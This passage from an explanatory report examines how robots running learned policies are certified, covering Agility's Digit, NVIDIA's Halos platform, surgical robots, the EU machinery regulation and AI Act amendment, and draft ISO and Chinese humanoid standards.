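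The safety claim depends on equipment around the policy, which Agility revised several times. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that early versions had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. They next put a safety controller inside the robot, to step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, and added a stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d. Agility judged that even this could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it put every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

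Agility wants to remove the barriers with its next model. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported the launch in September. The new Digit has to detect people and keep a safe distance from them, so perception software does a job that the barrier used to do. In June, NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the computer for this detection, described final third-party certification as a future step, and the launch does not show that Agility has completed it. Even if Digit is certified, the certificate might cover only whether it detects people and stops in time, not how it chooses which bin to lift.

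Agility expects safety evidence to get harder to produce as its robots move from factories to shops and homes. It chose industrial sites first because it could make and check assumptions about the people and spaces there.

### Certified platforms

A platform certificate covers even less of what a robot does. In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, a safety operating system and software for building safety functions. NVIDIA describes one part of the computer, which has its own power supply and clock, as "SIL 3 capable". A designer can use that part in a SIL 3 safety function if the rest of the function, including the sensors and brakes, is also good enough for SIL 3. This does not give a safety level to a VLA that runs elsewhere on the same computer.

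A robot maker that uses Halos goes through two assessments. NVIDIA's own laboratory checks whether the maker has integrated Halos correctly and issues an inspection certificate. The maker then takes that certificate to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the finished system. The outside certificate deserves more weight because NVIDIA profits when its customers pass, although the US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory for competence and impartiality. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robotics version of the platform for "certification readiness", so it was not yet certified.

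The forklift in the table is NVIDIA's worked example. Inside a trailer, a driverless forklift's safety sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles and keep slowing or stopping it. Cameras in the building therefore watch the loading area. When the vision software detects nobody there and the forklift is inside the trailer, a small program on the isolated part of the computer mutes the forklift's own safety system. The program turns the system back on if a worker steps into the area or if a monitor flags the images as unreliable, for instance because a light has gone out or steam has covered a lens.

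Here a learned model does perform part of a safety function, because a worker it missed could walk up to a forklift whose protection was off. This makes it the most relevant of the four cases to generalist policies. But the model only has to detect workers in one place, and engineers can reproduce the ways it might fail in tests. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept, an earlier and easier stage than certifying an installation.

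### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have a longer history of approval, but with the best-known ones a surgeon makes the decisions. The FDA first cleared the da Vinci robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000. A surgeon controls its instruments from a console, and the clearance covers only specified kinds of procedure. For most surgical robots, the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

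TSolution One, which the FDA cleared for knee replacement in 2019, acts more independently. The surgeon plans the cuts on a scan and clamps the leg to the robot. The robot then mills the bone by itself and stops if it detects that the bone has moved. It follows a fixed plan instead of a learned policy and relies on a fixture much as a factory robot does.

The FDA also has a partial answer to the problem of updates. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a plan with its device that describes future software changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as they stay within the device's intended use. A similar rule for household robots could allow an update that helps the robot grip plates better, but not one that has it start giving people their medicine.

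### The European Union's new rules

From 20 January 2027, the EU machinery regulation replaces the 2006 directive and requires third-party assessment for six categories of product, including traditional ones such as vehicle lifts. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The remaining category covers machines with such a system built in, and the regulation requires third-party assessment only for that system.

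The rule applies to learned components that protect people by ensuring a safety function, such as a model that has to keep the kitchen robot from mixing cleaning agents. Using a VLA only to move the stacking arm does not by itself require a notified body. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learned models out of their safety functions, which is good engineering where possible.

It is less clear which models count as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation gives no technical definition and that most models stop learning before they are sold. The category could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or it could also include models whose weights were learned in training and then frozen. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but it would exempt a frozen VLA that is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

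The regulation also forbids the control system of a self-evolving machine from causing "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and requires that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions. A manufacturer could try to define the task as "housework", but its risk assessment would then have to cover housework. The restriction to a defined task is about as close as the law comes to ruling out an open-ended list of tasks, and it applies only to machines that count as self-evolving.

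Until recently, a robot with a safety-related AI system could have fallen under both this regulation and the EU's AI Act. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed that on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will now apply to machinery through the machinery regulation, so a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under each law.

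Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the European Commission must add those requirements to the machinery regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The machinery regulation may therefore apply without them for up to 18 months. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has recognised some.

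The amending law also clarifies that an AI system is not a safety component if it only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot exempt a kitchen robot's model just by calling it a convenience feature. Whether the model is high-risk under the AI Act also depends on whether the product needs third-party assessment, which in turn depends on the unclear meaning of "self-evolving".

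### Standards for humanoids and household robots

The standards that humanoid manufacturers would use to show compliance are late. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It applies only to the robot, leaving the integration of applications to a second part that ISO has yet to develop. Like the standard for industrial arms, it excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

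The kitchen robot falls under a different standard, the revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. It covers personal and commercial service robots, including their physical contact with people. The revision was at the final draft stage in June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news summary from September, reports that, according to a buyers' guide, none of five relevant ISO texts, including these two, had been published. The summary adds that the same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job, so a buyer has to decide how the robot will be used before choosing the standard.

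China plans to write standards and deploy robots at the same time. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry, open for comment until 23 September. It proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading a robot's capabilities and a unique identifier for each robot. It also proposes requirements for "structured and semi-structured" factory settings. The ministry wants to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, well before most of these standards are due.

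A capability grade could help a buyer but would not establish that a robot is safe. The identifiers may be useful for safety because investigators could use them to link an injury to a particular robot and, if the maker keeps good records, to the version of the policy it was running.

### What do the rules miss?

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed policy in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. They conclude that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover all the risks from robots that act on general-purpose AI. They argue that existing robot rules suit machines with little autonomy, and that a robot that keeps learning undermines tests that assume a fixed product. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, clearer liability and more safety research.

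They also described the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules as confusing and tangled, but the 2026 amendment has since removed much of it. The amendment doesn't provide a way to test a robot on tasks that nobody has listed, and a general duty to certify wouldn't either. Under a compulsory scheme, certifiers would still have to assess each application.

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, has asked US policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation, Le Fil Robotique reports. The argument has some merit, since most people who know how walking robots fall work for the companies that build them. Agility contributes to ISO 25785-1 and to a planned specification on AI in safety functions. It wants the planned specification to include measured rates of AI failure and monitoring in use. But a company that helps write a standard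 has an interest in making sure it can meet that standard. Agility's former product chief, Melonee Wise, complained that humanoid makers were "silent with regards to safety", according to Tech Briefs (2025).

Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Perlo and colleagues also favour industry-led standards while legislation catches up. The two sides differ on whether a company may ignore the standards, which matters most for the companies least likely to follow them voluntarily.

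### Has anyone approved an open-ended list of tasks?

No regulator or certifier appears to have approved a generalist robot so far. Each robot in the table does one task or a short list of tasks, and its approval or inspection depends on a particular place, a person in charge, or both. However, the United States does not generally require approval before a company sells a consumer product, and in the EU a manufacturer can assess many machines itself. A robot that follows open-ended instructions could therefore be sold legally for home use without any outside body having judged it safe.

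Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside barriers within 18 months, although the standards are not ready. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems they need to learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that claim, but the history of robotaxis makes it plausible. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, even though driving is a single task with well-documented human crash rates.

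If approvals are narrow because the technology is young, they should widen as evidence accumulates, and to some extent they have. Waymo has added cities, and Agility says that its field evaluation helped it move Digit from one warehouse job to a second. But Waymo's cars do the same task in each city, and Agility could describe Digit's second job beforehand. Neither example shows that a good record on listed tasks would justify approval for unlisted ones.

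The approvals so far cannot show that such a step is impossible either, since no regulator appears to have examined a serious application for it. Part of the obstacle is legal. Lawmakers could change a rule that demands a defined task, but a robot would still have to tell a glass of bleach from a glass of water, which look alike. A regulator could learn more by approving a household robot for twenty tasks and requiring its maker to report injuries, near misses and hours of use for each. Before approving ten more, it could ask the maker to predict their injury rates from the data on the first twenty. If the predictions kept failing, more years of the same kind of experience would not be enough to predict the risks of new tasks.
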